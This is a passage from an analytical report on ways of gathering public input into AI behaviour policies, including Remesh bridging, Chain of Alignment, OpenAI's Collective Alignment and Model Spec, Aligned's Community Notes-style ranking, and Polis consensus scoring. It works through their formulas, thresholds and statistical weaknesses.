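The team did not produce the second policy it would have needed to measure what the ranking contributed, one drafted from the responses with the highest overall agreement and put through the same editing and voting. The two policies might have been similar, because the responses with the most agreement in their least supportive segment also tended to have high overall agreement. A policy that GPT-4 or the doctors wrote without public input would have been another useful comparison, because many Americans might support telling users in a life-threatening emergency to call for help, whoever proposed it.

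The later editing makes it even harder to isolate how much the ranking contributed to support for the policy. Facilitators removed weak drafts, experts supplied missing definitions, and the second dialogue exposed objections early enough to address them. Any of these steps could have raised support. Voters also learned how the team had developed the policy, and some may have approved it because they liked the procedure. In the final dialogues, 82% said they would trust the process to produce a policy that reflects informed public consensus, compared with 69% in the first dialogues.

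Recruitment is a further source of doubt, and here the paper allows a rough calculation. These are its figures for the medical policy, alongside a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center:

| Opinion of AI | Share of sample | Share of Americans (Pew) | Support for the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More excited than concerned | 31% | 10% | 87% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 43% | 36% | 78% |
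| More concerned than excited | 26% | 52% | 54% |

Replacing the sample's shares with Pew's lowers overall support from 75% to about 66%. Konya and colleagues estimate that true support could be as much as 10 points below the measured level in this case, the most skewed of the three. Both calculations leave the policy with a clear majority, but they assume that Pew's survey was accurate and still current, and that opinion of AI is the only imbalance worth correcting.

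The bridging result is weakened more. If the team had counted opinion of AI as one of its demographic divides, the lowest-segment support for the medical policy would have been 54%, not 70%. For a policy about AI assistants, the divide between people worried about AI and people excited by it seems at least as relevant as age or religion.

### Separating goals from rules

The next project, reported in *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), examined why people who want the same outcomes still disagree about policies. The paper argues that a vote on a rule mixes a judgment about which outcomes are desirable with a judgment about whether the rule will bring them about. Two people may both want a chatbot to keep a suicidal user alive but vote differently on a rule because one of them expects it to backfire. The paper proposes that the public set the objectives and experts write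 the rules for reaching them.

The team tested this on three kinds of conversation about mental health: general information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. For each, about 300 people in a first Remesh dialogue described good outcomes, bad outcomes and values a chatbot should respect. They wrote more than 1,000 statements, but only about ten people voted on each, so the segment figures again relied heavily on vote inference. The language model drafted objectives from statements with more than roughly 50% agreement in every segment, and seven mental health experts refined them. Another 300 or so people then voted on the objectives. The team kept those with more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every segment, thresholds it calls "somewhat arbitrary". This time the segments included household income, how often people used AI and how excited they were about it.

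Overall support for each set of objectives was between 96% and 98%, and support in the least supportive segment was between 92% and 96%. Konya and colleagues compare this with 76% for an earlier mental health policy and suggest that separating goals from predictions accounts for the increase. None of the three 2023 policies was about mental health, so they probably mean the mental health clause in the medical policy, which had exactly 76% support. That makes the comparison weaker than it sounds, because it would be between a single instruction about crises and whole lists of goals.

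The goals are also hard to oppose. People who disagree about what a chatbot should do can still endorse goals such as helping the user understand the issue better and avoid impulsive actions. The disagreement then passes to the experts, who write rules the public never voted on. One rule forbids unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as telling a user to leave a partner. Another forbids telling users that a recommendation will improve their symptoms, as opposed to saying that many people have found it helpful. It is reasonable to delegate questions of clinical evidence to clinicians, but less reasonable to delegate value judgments, such as how far to respect the choices of someone in distress.

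For each rule and objective, several experts said whether following the rule would make the objective more likely, less likely or neither. The alignment score is the share who said more likely minus the share who said less likely. After averaging over the objectives, the rules scored between 0.13 and 0.65, with a mean of 0.35. A score of 0.35 could mean that 35% expected a benefit, none expected harm and the rest expected no effect. These scores then served as weights in a formula for grading a chatbot's answer:

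grade = sum of (adherence to each rule × the rule's weight) ÷ sum of the weights

GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, rated how well an answer followed a rule, from −1 (broke it) to 1 (followed it). An answer that followed a rule with weight 0.6 and broke a rule with weight 0.2 would get a grade of (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5.

On 65 chatbot answers, the grades correlated strongly with the experts' own judgments of how well each answer served the objectives (r = 0.84). Counting all rules equally gave nearly the same correlation (0.83), so the weights made little difference. The result suggests that a language model can apply the experts' rules much as the experts would. It does not show whether the public would approve of the highly graded answers, since the public saw only the objectives. Konya and colleagues suggest using the grades to fine-tune models, block badly aligned outputs or check a model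 before release, but they report no deployment.

### From US samples to global dialogues

The largest later use of Remesh for questions about AI is Global Dialogues. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that works on public participation in AI, launched it in 2024 with Remesh and Prolific, according to CIP's *2024 Annual Report*. Prolific says the project includes 1,000 participants from over 70 countries every two months. This addresses one criticism of the 2023 runs, that they covered only the United States, but participants still have to be online.

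The purpose has also changed. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* describes sessions of 15 to 60 minutes in which some questions recur, so that researchers can track opinion over time, and partners such as AI companies and governments can add their own. The main product is an open dataset. The organization's 2025 *Global Dialogues Challenge* was a competition to build things with the dataset, and OpenAI hosted an event on the results with its own researchers as moderator and judge.

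CIP also invites organizations to become a "committed audience" by promising to consider the public's views in their decisions. It says OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute made such commitments for its earlier consultations in 2023 and 2024. The organizations still make the decisions, and CIP doesn't name any rule in a deployed model that came from Global Dialogues in its description of the project.

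### Public input in OpenAI's Model Spec

There is no clear evidence that OpenAI adopted any clause from the three 2023 policies. Its *Model Spec* overlaps with them in places, for example in refusing instructions for making weapons, but a company would probably write such a rule anyway. The policy on conflicts, however, would keep descriptions of killing and torture abstract, while the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows even extreme gore in suitable historical and news contexts.

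Public input did reach the Model Spec by another route, OpenAI's Collective Alignment team. By February 2025, the company had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people and, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, early findings had directly informed some changes.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) gave a fuller account. Participants in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their rankings. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and an automated system each proposed changes to the Spec to reduce these disagreements, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided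 which to accept.

OpenAI looked for preferences that the crowd shared, but it describes no ranking that, like the one in the Remesh process, required approval from every segment. It left disagreements among participants for future research. It also did not ask participants to approve the final proposals, whereas Konya and colleagues put their finished policies to a public vote. But participants judged actual answers, so they did not have to guess how an abstract clause would work in practice, which is the difficulty that *Chain of Alignment* set out to remove.

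OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* confirm that the Model Spec update of 12 September 2025 included improvements based on this input, but do not list them. A news summary, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), reports that OpenAI clarified that the assistant may write content for a broad audience on any political topic. It adds that OpenAI refused a popular request for more tailored political content, because of the risk of mass individual targeting, and deferred a request to allow erotica for consenting adults. The October version of the Spec fits this account. It permits a general speech for a candidate, forbids messages aimed at a particular person or group, and describes erotica in age-appropriate settings as something OpenAI is still exploring.

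The team's later research moved further from choosing clauses. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected the public's rankings of answers to contested prompts, together with rubrics, which are explicit criteria for judging an answer. Scores based on the rubrics predicted rankings the researchers had held back and revealed differences in behavior among models in the GPT-5 family. The rubrics give OpenAI a way to see which values lie behind a preference, but they don't settle which preference should win when people disagree.

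OpenAI itself decides what goes into the Model Spec. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one input, along with safety policy, problems found in testing and the needs of new products. The Spec usually describes how the company expects its models to behave within about three months, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow it. A change in the text is therefore evidence that the public influenced OpenAI's stated intentions, but only indirect evidence about how ChatGPT answers.

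## How Aligned adapted the Community Notes model

Aligned scores a guideline on the approval that remains after accounting for the main disagreement among its users, without dividing them into segments. Energize AI took this model from Community Notes but changed its penalties and the rules for accepting an item. As a result, a guideline can pass after only five ratings, but even 95% support may not be enough on a platform where most guidelines are popular.

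### Writing and rating a guideline

On Aligned, a user proposes a guideline, an AI model refines the wording, and other users rate the result as helpful or not. Notes from the presentation *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* include avoiding partisan language in this process. Aligned's team considered a shared Google document too messy for collecting input. It named simplicity, scalability and transparency as its principles, and wanted a constitution that both people and machines could read.

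In Aligned, unlike in the Collective Dialogues process, the AI edits guidelines before people rate them, so people rate the text that may enter the constitution. Neutral wording can also raise a guideline's ratings. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), Twitter's paper on the Community Notes model, describes how people may reject a well-sourced note because its language seems biased or argumentative. An edit that changes only the tone removes this needless obstacle, but an edit can also weaken the content. For example, if a user proposes that an assistant should never lecture people about their diet, and the AI turns this into a rule about discussing diet respectfully, more people will probably accept the new rule because it is less strict.

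### How the model separates partisan praise from shared praise

Birdwatch originally recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. When most of the raters came from one political camp, that camp could get a note recommended on its own. Twitter replaced the rule with the bridging model on 28 February 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). It told contributors, through a banner in the rating interface, that majority rule would no longer decide a note's status.

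The model predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + i_user + i_item + f_user × f_item

The item is a note on Birdwatch and a guideline on Aligned. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The number μ is the overall tendency to rate items helpful, and i_user is how generous the user is. The two factors place the user and the item on the main line of disagreement. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The item's intercept, i_item, measures how helpful users find the item after accounting for the other terms, and it serves as the item's score.

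The software starts from arbitrary numbers and adjusts them in small steps to make its predictions fit the ratings better, without any information about which camps exist. Users who rate items alike therefore tend to end up with similar factors. On X, the resulting axis largely reflects political ideology. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the axis's direction is arbitrary. Reversing the sign of every factor leaves each product unchanged, so a positive factor does not stand for a particular party.

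The model can fit the ratings well whether it attributes more of the praise to the factors or to the intercept. The software therefore adds a penalty that grows with each number's distance from zero, and looks for the lowest total of prediction errors and penalties. In Birdwatch, the penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept but only 0.03 times the square of each factor, so the model tends to attribute praise to the factors. Wojcik and colleagues chose this imbalance because they thought promoting a bad note was worse than missing a good one.

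For example, suppose the model has placed everyone in camp A at +1 and everyone in camp B at −1, and μ plus the user intercept is 0.3 for every user. The table shows the results for three items, ignoring the slight shrinkage that the penalties cause.

| Ratings | Average rating | Item's intercept | Item's factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both camps rate it helpful | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| A rates it helpful, B rates it unhelpful, in equal numbers | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
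| Only A rates it, always as helpful | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

Any factor that raised the first item's prediction for camp A would lower it for camp B, so the factors can't explain the praise and the intercept must account for the whole missing 0.7. For the second item, an intercept of 0.2 accounts for the average and the factor for the split.

The third item shows the effect of the unequal penalties. Camp B didn't rate it, so any intercept and factor that add up to 0.7 fit the data equally well. The total penalty is lowest when the factor is five times the intercept. The item has a perfect average rating and would have passed under the old 84% rule, but it scores below the item that camp B rejected.

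In Twitter's survey, members of both parties found the notes chosen by this model more helpful than those chosen by the baseline rules, and the gain was larger among Republicans.

Both Birdwatch and Aligned use a single factor for each user and item, so they represent only one line of disagreement. Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second factor barely reduced the error on held-out ratings, from 0.076 to 0.073. Goyal and colleagues defend using a single factor by pointing to the US Congress, where one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in roll-call votes. They add that a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of all notes, which leaves little data for estimating more factors.

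The argument about sparse data also applies to Aligned, but the comparison with Congress is weaker there. Legislators vote under party discipline on subjects that parties have fought over for decades. Aligned's users might divide one way over medical advice and another way over political speech. With only one axis, the model would represent the stronger division and could treat the other as noise. A guideline that one side of the weaker division disliked might then get a high intercept just because that side was small.

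### What X requires before it shows a note

X still uses this model at the core of Community Notes but has added other tests. Under the current rules, as described in *Needs More Ratings* (2026), a note must have an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5. Its helpful ratings must also outnumber its unhelpful ones by a large enough margin. The limit on the factor excludes notes that score well but still appeal much more to one side.

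The number of ratings affects the intercept as well. Goyal and colleagues give an approximate formula for it:

intercept = sum of adjusted ratings ÷ (number of ratings + penalty)

An adjusted rating is the rating minus everything in the prediction except the note's intercept. The penalty is a fixed number, so it matters less as ratings accumulate. *Needs More Ratings* describes this effect as a threshold that falls with each additional rating. With k ratings and a penalty of λ, the average adjusted rating must reach 0.40 × (1 + λ/k). If λ were 5, a note with five ratings would need an average of 0.80, while a note with 50 ratings would need only 0.44.

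This caution keeps many notes off the site. *Needs More Ratings* counts 529,847 notes that met every other condition of the core model but had too low an intercept. It also finds that an extra helpful rating from a rater on the note's own side can lower the note's intercept, because the model may then attribute more of the note's support to viewpoint.

X also limits whose ratings count. The model leaves out people with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five (*COMMUNITYNOTES*, 2025). After a first run, the software removes raters whose judgments often conflicted with the model's provisional decisions, then runs the model again. In the original Birdwatch version, a rater needed to match at least 66% of those decisions. Together with a similar test for note writers, this filter removed about half of all raters and ratings.

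Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) describes a higher bar for notes that draw many "incorrect" ratings from people the model predicted would not object. X also runs several versions of the model on different parts of the data, including versions for particular topics and for countries where the program is new.

Since March 2025, Community Notes has waited at least 30 minutes before showing any note that passes, while more ratings come in. The wait can last up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note will lose its status. The status can change until two weeks after the note's creation, when X locks it permanently.

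### The rules in Aligned's code

OpenAI's repository for the grant projects includes the code that selected guidelines for Aligned's constitution, Energize AI's *Aggregation Module* (2023). It uses the same prediction formula and the same two penalty weights as Birdwatch, and its comments credit the Community Notes documentation. The software looks for the numbers that minimize

[E + 0.15 × (N μ² + Σ n_u i_u² + Σ n_g i_g²) + 0.03 × (Σ n_u |f_u| + Σ n_g |f_g|)] / N

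Here E is the sum of the squared prediction errors, and N is the total number of ratings on the platform. User u has given n_u ratings, and guideline g has received n_g. The vertical bars mean absolute value, the size of a number without its sign.

Unlike the X model, this formula multiplies each penalty by the number of ratings involved, so the penalties no longer weigh more heavily on items with few ratings. It also penalizes the absolute value of a factor rather than its square.

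To enter the constitution, a guideline then needs an intercept above 0.375, at least five ratings, and raw support (the share of its ratings that are helpful) of at least 80%. The table compares these rules with the ones on X.

| | Community Notes on X | Aligned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values of a rating | Helpful 1, somewhat helpful 0.5, not helpful 0 | Helpful 1, anything else 0 |
| Intercept | At least 0.40 | Above 0.375 |
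| Item's factor | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | No limit |
| Support before any adjustment | Minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings | At least 80% helpful |
| Ratings on the item | At least 5 | At least 5 |
| Whose ratings count | People with enough ratings and a record of matching outcomes | Everyone |
| Effect of few ratings | Higher bar | No change |
| Waiting period | At least 30 minutes | None |

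Aligned's requirement of 80% raw support resembles the 84% rule that Twitter abandoned, but Aligned uses it alongside the bridging model. The intercept can exclude a guideline that has excellent ratings from only one camp, as in the earlier example, and the raw-support rule filters out guidelines that score highly in the model even though many raters said no.

If two camps rate a guideline in equal numbers, the 80% raw-support rule alone ensures that any guideline that passes has the approval of at least 60% of each camp's raters, because even unanimous support in one camp cannot offset a lower figure in the other. But if nine in ten raters come from one camp, a guideline can reach 80% without any approval from the other. The bridging model is therefore most useful when one side supplies most of the ratings.

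Aligned counts everyone's ratings, which removes a defense against careless or malicious raters, but there is a good reason to leave out X's filter. A fact-checking note can be right or wrong, so a rater who keeps disagreeing with the final decisions may be unreliable. With rules for AI behavior, the same pattern may only mean that the person holds minority values, and removing such people would make users look more united than they are. Goyal and colleagues propose a gentler method for X, which gives more influence to raters whose ratings track a note's estimated quality after the model accounts for viewpoint. This method matched the standard model's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings, but it would have a similar drawback on Aligned.

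The code also calculates the score that each accepted guideline receives:

score = (1.1 − raw support) × intercept + raw support − 0.1

In other words, the score starts 10 points below raw support and then covers a fraction of the remaining distance to 100%. The intercept sets that fraction.

| Raw support | Intercept | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.375 | 81% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 88% |
| 90% | 0.40 | 88% |
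| 100% | 0.48 | 95% |

No accepted guideline can score below 81%, and the score can be higher than the share of raters who approved. The score is useful for ordering the list, but readers could easily mistake 88% for the percentage of people in favor. Raw support also affects the score more than the bridging intercept does. For a guideline with 90% support and an intercept of 0.40, ten more points of support would add 6 points to the score, while raising the intercept by 0.10 would add only 2.

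### Guidelines with few ratings

The next several results are calculations from the published code, and Energize AI did not report them. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that the software has run long enough to find the best-fitting numbers.

Because Aligned multiplies the intercept penalty by the number of ratings, the formula for a guideline's intercept becomes:

intercept = sum of adjusted ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 0.15 × number of ratings)

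The number of ratings cancels out, so the intercept is the average adjusted rating divided by 1.15. A guideline needs an average adjusted rating above 0.431 to get an intercept above 0.375, whether it has five ratings or 500. On X, the same average could be too low with five ratings and high enough with 500.

A small sample can easily mislead. Suppose 60% of all users would approve a guideline. If five of them rate it, the chance that at least four approve is

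5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 34%

About one such guideline in three would therefore meet the 80% requirement with the minimum number of ratings. The chance falls to 17% with ten ratings and 5% with 20. The platform can also reconsider a guideline as new ratings arrive, so an unpopular one may have several chances to pass by luck, although later ratings can remove it.

Energize AI could have avoided this with a higher minimum number of ratings or a fixed penalty like the one on X. But if every guideline had needed 50 ratings, a new platform with few users would have had a very short constitution. A wrongly accepted guideline also does less damage than a false note under a viral post, as long as the constitution is experimental and people can keep rating the guideline. The case for a low minimum would be much weaker if an AI company trained a model on the constitution.

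### A bar that rises with average approval

Whether four approvals out of five are enough also depends on how popular the other guidelines are, because the intercept measures how well a guideline does relative to them. To see how this affects the share of approvals a guideline needs, suppose all users are equally generous and all the factors are zero, so that there are no camps.

Let R be the average rating on the platform. The formula penalizes μ, the user intercepts and the guideline intercepts equally, so the best fit divides the average rating evenly among the three. Each gets R/3.15, where the extra 0.15 reflects the small part that the penalties leave unexplained. A guideline with support p then has an average adjusted rating of

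p − 2R/3.15

This has to exceed 0.431, so the guideline passes only if

p > 0.431 + 0.635 R

| Average support on the platform | Support a guideline needs |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 81% |
| 70% | 88% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | More than 100% |

When average support is below about 58%, the fixed 80% requirement is stricter than the intercept test. Above that, the intercept test is stricter. When average support is 90%, no guideline can pass, even if every rater approves it.

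The threshold may have suited Birdwatch better than Aligned. About 58% of the ratings in Birdwatch's early data were "helpful", and at that average the calculation gives a threshold of almost exactly 80%. But Birdwatch contributors were judging notes on disputed posts. On Aligned, where AI has already removed partisan language, people may well approve more of what they see. Because the threshold rises with average approval, each proposal would need more support as the proposals improved.

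If guidelines had to beat the average level of support, some good ones could no longer qualify once users stopped proposing bad ones, because the average would rise. Someone could also help a favorite guideline by adding proposals that everyone rejects, which would lower the average. A relative standard makes more sense for choosing the best few items from a long list than for deciding whether the public accepts a rule, since that shouldn't depend on what else people proposed.

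The higher bar does protect against some of the lucky samples. These are the chances for a guideline that 60% of users would approve, with average support on the platform at 70%:

| Number of ratings | Chance of at least 80% raw support | Chance of also clearing the 88% bar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 34% | 8% |
| 10 | 17% | 5% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.4% |

With five ratings, all five must be positive to exceed 88%. This protection would disappear if the platform's average were low.

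The support a guideline needs also depends on who rates it. If its raters are usually harsh, the model subtracts their low user intercepts, which raises the guideline's own intercept for a given level of support. If those user intercepts were 0.1 lower than average, the support needed to pass the intercept test in the example would drop from 88% to 78%, but the guideline would still need 80% to meet the raw-support rule.

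### Divisions the model can miss

The absolute-value penalty makes it harder for the model to capture moderate disagreement. Birdwatch squares each factor, so its penalty on a small factor is close to zero, while Aligned's penalty shrinks only in proportion to the factor. Small factors also have little effect on predictions because the model multiplies the user's factor by the guideline's. If both are 0.1, the predicted rating changes by just 0.01. The penalty on such factors outweighs the improvement in predictions, so the best fit may leave them at zero.

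Suppose users form two equal camps, with half the guidelines more popular in one camp and half in the other, all by the same margin. Under Aligned's penalty, using the factors reduces the total loss only if that margin exceeds about 29 percentage points. With a squared penalty of the same weight, 6 points would be enough. Aligned's model would therefore treat the two camps as one if each guideline had 95% support in one camp and 70% in the other, a margin of 25 points.

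This may not matter much when both camps rate in equal numbers, since the raw-support rule already requires substantial approval from each. It matters more when most raters come from one side, because the intercept then reflects that side's higher support with little correction for the missing raters. Energize AI may also have wanted the model to ignore small differences, which could easily be noise on a platform of a few hundred people.

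The software may also stop too early. It gives each new guideline a random intercept between 0 and 1, then improves the numbers in steps. The run recorded in the code stopped after 100 steps, the minimum, because the overall fit had almost stopped improving. Some numbers may not have settled by then, since a guideline with few ratings has little influence on the overall fit.

The size of each step is proportional to the guideline's share of all ratings. If a guideline has 1% of the ratings and the other numbers stay fixed, each step shrinks the distance between its current intercept and the best-fitting one by 0.23%, so 79% of the distance remains after 100 steps. A guideline that starts at 0.9 but has a best-fitting intercept of 0.2 would still be at about 0.75, far above the threshold. One that starts at 0.1 but has a best-fitting intercept of 0.5 would be at about 0.18 and would fail.

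About 62% of random starting values are above 0.375. A new guideline with a very small share of the ratings would therefore have about a 62% chance of passing the intercept test after one such run, almost regardless of what its raters thought. Their ratings would affect its selection almost entirely through the raw-support rule.

The software saves its results and starts the next run from them, so the influence of the random start fades with each run. Three runs of 100 steps would halve that influence for a guideline with 1% of the ratings, while a guideline with 0.1% would need about 30 runs. Older guidelines may therefore have had reliable intercepts if Energize AI ran the code often, but the code does not set a schedule.

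New users face a similar problem because their factors also start at random values between 0 and 1, which puts them all on the same side of the axis until their ratings move them. On X, penalties keep a new rater near zero until there is enough evidence to place them. Goyal and colleagues warn that X's approach can make a partisan newcomer look like a neutral rater, whose approval is especially valuable to a note.

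### The trial and what followed

Shaotran and colleagues report that the 30 guidelines from Aligned's first tests had 93% overall support. In these tests, users wrote and rated enough proposals to fill a list within the grant period. The platform accepts only guidelines with high support, so the 93% figure is less informative than it looks.

If the 93% figure is an average over the accepted guidelines, the rules alone guarantee that it is at least 80%. If average support on the platform were 70%, the intercept test would raise that minimum to 88%, and 93% would be in the middle of the possible range. The figure probably isn't the average for all proposals, including rejected ones. By the earlier calculation, an average that high would have meant that no guidelines were accepted, unless the camps, differences between users or unfinished runs changed the result.

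Using the same ratings to select guidelines and to measure their popularity also exaggerates support. If each guideline in a large set had the approval of exactly 75% of users and received ten ratings, just over half would by chance get eight or more approvals and meet the 80% rule. Their measured support would average about 86%, although the true support for each is 75%.

A vote by new participants would remove this exaggeration. Konya and colleagues held one for each of their policies, so their lower figures are better evidence of public approval than a higher figure based on the ratings used for selection. The two projects also asked about different things. A Remesh participant could reject an entire policy, whereas a set of guidelines could have 93% support even if many people each strongly objected to one of them.

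Overall support also doesn't reveal whether a particular group dissented. If everyone in a group making up 90% of raters approves, and only 30% of the remaining raters do, overall support is still 93%. Under lowest-segment agreement, the smaller group's 30% approval would have set the score if the organizers had defined that group as a segment. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* describes Energize AI's process as designed to find proposals with strong support across polarized groups. The model's factors are the only part of the code that represents such groups. The code can optionally download participants' demographic data from Prolific, but only after the selection, so the data doesn't affect which guidelines pass.

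Shaotran and colleagues hoped Aligned would eventually help govern superintelligence, and they invited other AI labs and teams to connect to it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers OpenAI's grant program, concludes that efforts to democratize the governance of AI alignment "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted", although major AI companies have explored them.

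## How Polis measures consensus across opinion groups

Polis sorts participants into two to five opinion groups, whereas Aligned places each person on an axis of disagreement. Polis scores a statement by multiplying the groups' estimated rates of agreement with it, so even a small group can lower the score sharply if it mostly disagrees. The scores are useful for sorting statements within one conversation but hard to compare across conversations, because they fall as the number of groups rises.

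### From votes to opinion groups

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues describe in *Polis* (2021) how conversations work on the tool they developed. Organizers write an open prompt and can add a few seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can submit their own statements but can't reply to other people's, which makes it harder to drag the conversation off topic. Moderators remove irrelevant or abusive statements.

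Polis shows some statements more often than others, in proportion to a priority score:

priority = [agreement rate × (1 − pass rate) × (1 + extremity) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

N is the number of votes on the statement so far, and extremity measures how much a vote on it helps place a person among the others. The last factor falls from 9 for a new statement to 2 after 15 votes, so new statements are much more likely to appear. Because of the square, a statement with 80% agreement is four times as likely to appear as an otherwise similar one with 40%. Statements that most people reject therefore gather votes slowly, which leaves less evidence about who supports them.

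In the vote matrix, Polis records an agree vote as 1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. It fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement, a much cruder guess than Remesh's prediction for each person. Polis uses these guesses only to form the groups, and calculates the agreement rates in the final score from the votes people cast. It leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes, a minimum that Small and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary".

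Each participant is now a row of perhaps 100 numbers. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the rows differ most, and Polis keeps the first two as the axes of a map. People who vote alike end up close together. Those who have voted on few statements land near the center because their rows consist mostly of averages, so Polis multiplies their distance from the center by √(all statements ÷ statements they voted on). For someone who has voted on 25 of 100 statements, the factor is 2.

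An algorithm called k-means then divides the map into groups. It assigns each person to the nearest of several center points, moves each center to the average position of its members, and repeats. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how close people are to their own group compared with the others. A new number of groups must score best four times in a row before the display changes. Because the minimum is two, Polis divides participants even when they agree about almost everything.

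The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, acknowledges in *Opinion Groups* that there is no single right way to detect groups. It describes k-means as old and limited in the patterns it can find, but predictable and easy to interpret.

In Taiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber, Polis found a clear main division between one group in favor of Uber and one against. Close to 2,000 people took part, of whom 1,238 cast at least seven votes, and 98 statements remained after moderation. The map's first axis, which separated the two groups, accounted for 22% of the variation in the votes. The second, which seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation, accounted for 6.2%. The map therefore left out more than 70% of the variation. Much of it may have been individual quirks, but a smaller shared disagreement could have gone unnoticed.

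### Multiplying the agreement rates

Once the groups exist, Polis scores each statement on group-informed consensus, which Small and colleagues call "group-aware consensus". If A_g people in group g agree with a statement and N_g people in that group have voted on it, then:

group-informed consensus = product over all groups of (A_g + 1) / (N_g + 2)

Passes count toward N_g, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagree vote does. Here are two invented statements in a conversation with two groups:

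| Statement | Larger group | Smaller group | Overall agreement | Group-informed consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 90 of 100 agree | 8 of 20 agree | 82% | 91/102 × 9/22 = 0.36 |
| Y | 70 of 100 agree | 14 of 20 agree | 70% | 71/102 × 15/22 = 0.47 |

X is more popular overall, but Y scores higher because both groups mostly accept it. The score estimates the chance that two people, one picked at random from each group, would both agree with a statement.

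The added 1 and 2 have the same effect as giving every group one imaginary agree vote and one imaginary disagree vote. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, this sets the estimate at one half when a group has cast no votes, and it avoids division by zero. The imaginary votes matter most in small groups:

| Votes from the group | Estimate if all agree | Estimate if none agree |
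| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

This caution is sensible because two votes are weak evidence of a group's opinion, but it also weakens the protection for small groups. The Computational Democracy Project says that even one small group united against a statement can keep its score low when every other group is unanimously in favor. Whether it can depends on how many votes the group has cast. Suppose four groups each cast 100 votes on a statement, all in favor, and a fifth casts two, both against. The statement scores 0.24. If 75% of the votes in each large group and both votes in the fifth favor another statement, that statement scores only 0.23.

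The rival scores badly because it loses a quarter of its score in each of the four large groups. Since every group can lower the score in this way, a statement's score depends heavily on how many groups there are. With 80% agreement in every group and plenty of votes, it is 0.64 with two groups, 0.51 with three, 0.41 with four and 0.33 with five. A score of 0.5 could therefore mean modest support in one conversation and strong support in another. Taking the square root for two groups, the cube root for three and so on would correct for this, giving 0.80 in all four cases.

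The root would not solve a related problem, which is that splitting a group can change the order of statements within a single conversation even if nobody changes a vote. Suppose statement A has 90% support in the first group and 60% in the second, while statement B has 70% and 74%. A leads by 0.54 to 0.52. If the algorithm then splits the second group into two groups with identical views, that group's opinion counts twice, and B leads by 0.38 to 0.32.

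### Keeping disagreement in view

Polis uses a separate measure to find the statements that distinguish each group. For agree votes, this measure is the group's estimated agreement rate divided by everyone else's, with the same imaginary votes added. If 45 of a group's 50 voters agree with a statement and 20 of the 100 other voters do, the ratio is (46/52) ÷ (21/102), or about 4.3. Polis multiplies the ratio by a statistic that grows with the strength of the evidence, so a statement can't reach the top because of a few chance votes. If a group has no distinctive statements that it agrees with, Polis looks for ones it rejects.

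The statement in this example would have a group-informed consensus of 0.18 and would rank near the bottom of a list of common ground. Polis can display it beside the consensus statements to show what one group believes.

In the Uber consultation, both groups agreed that safety was the top priority and that drivers should have liability insurance for their passengers. They disagreed about UberX, Uber's service with private drivers. The statements that defined the opposing group included one calling for UberX to be shut down immediately, while those that defined the supporting group included one saying that its protections for passengers were already sufficient. Someone who read only the points of agreement could have underestimated this conflict, which officials needed to know about because they had to decide whether Uber could operate.

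The divisive statements can also help people find wording that more of them accept. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers were rude, but they didn't dispute that taxi service could improve. A statement that the government should improve the supervision of taxis as it faced the challenge from Uber won broad support.

The Computational Democracy Project's guide to Polis warns of "engineering false consensus", and showing both kinds of statement partly guards against this. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar combination for social media, with feeds that show what communities have in common and also give each community a fair share of attention. Polis does not formally guarantee each group such a share.

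### The case for multiplying

Small and colleagues describe Polis's treatment of missing votes and its method of choosing which statements to show as "somewhat ad hoc". They defend the product, however, as protection from the tyranny of the majority and a way to respect minority dissent. This is a good reason to lower the score when one group dissents, but not a reason to use a product in particular. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which uses Polis data, takes the lower of two groups' agreement rates instead.

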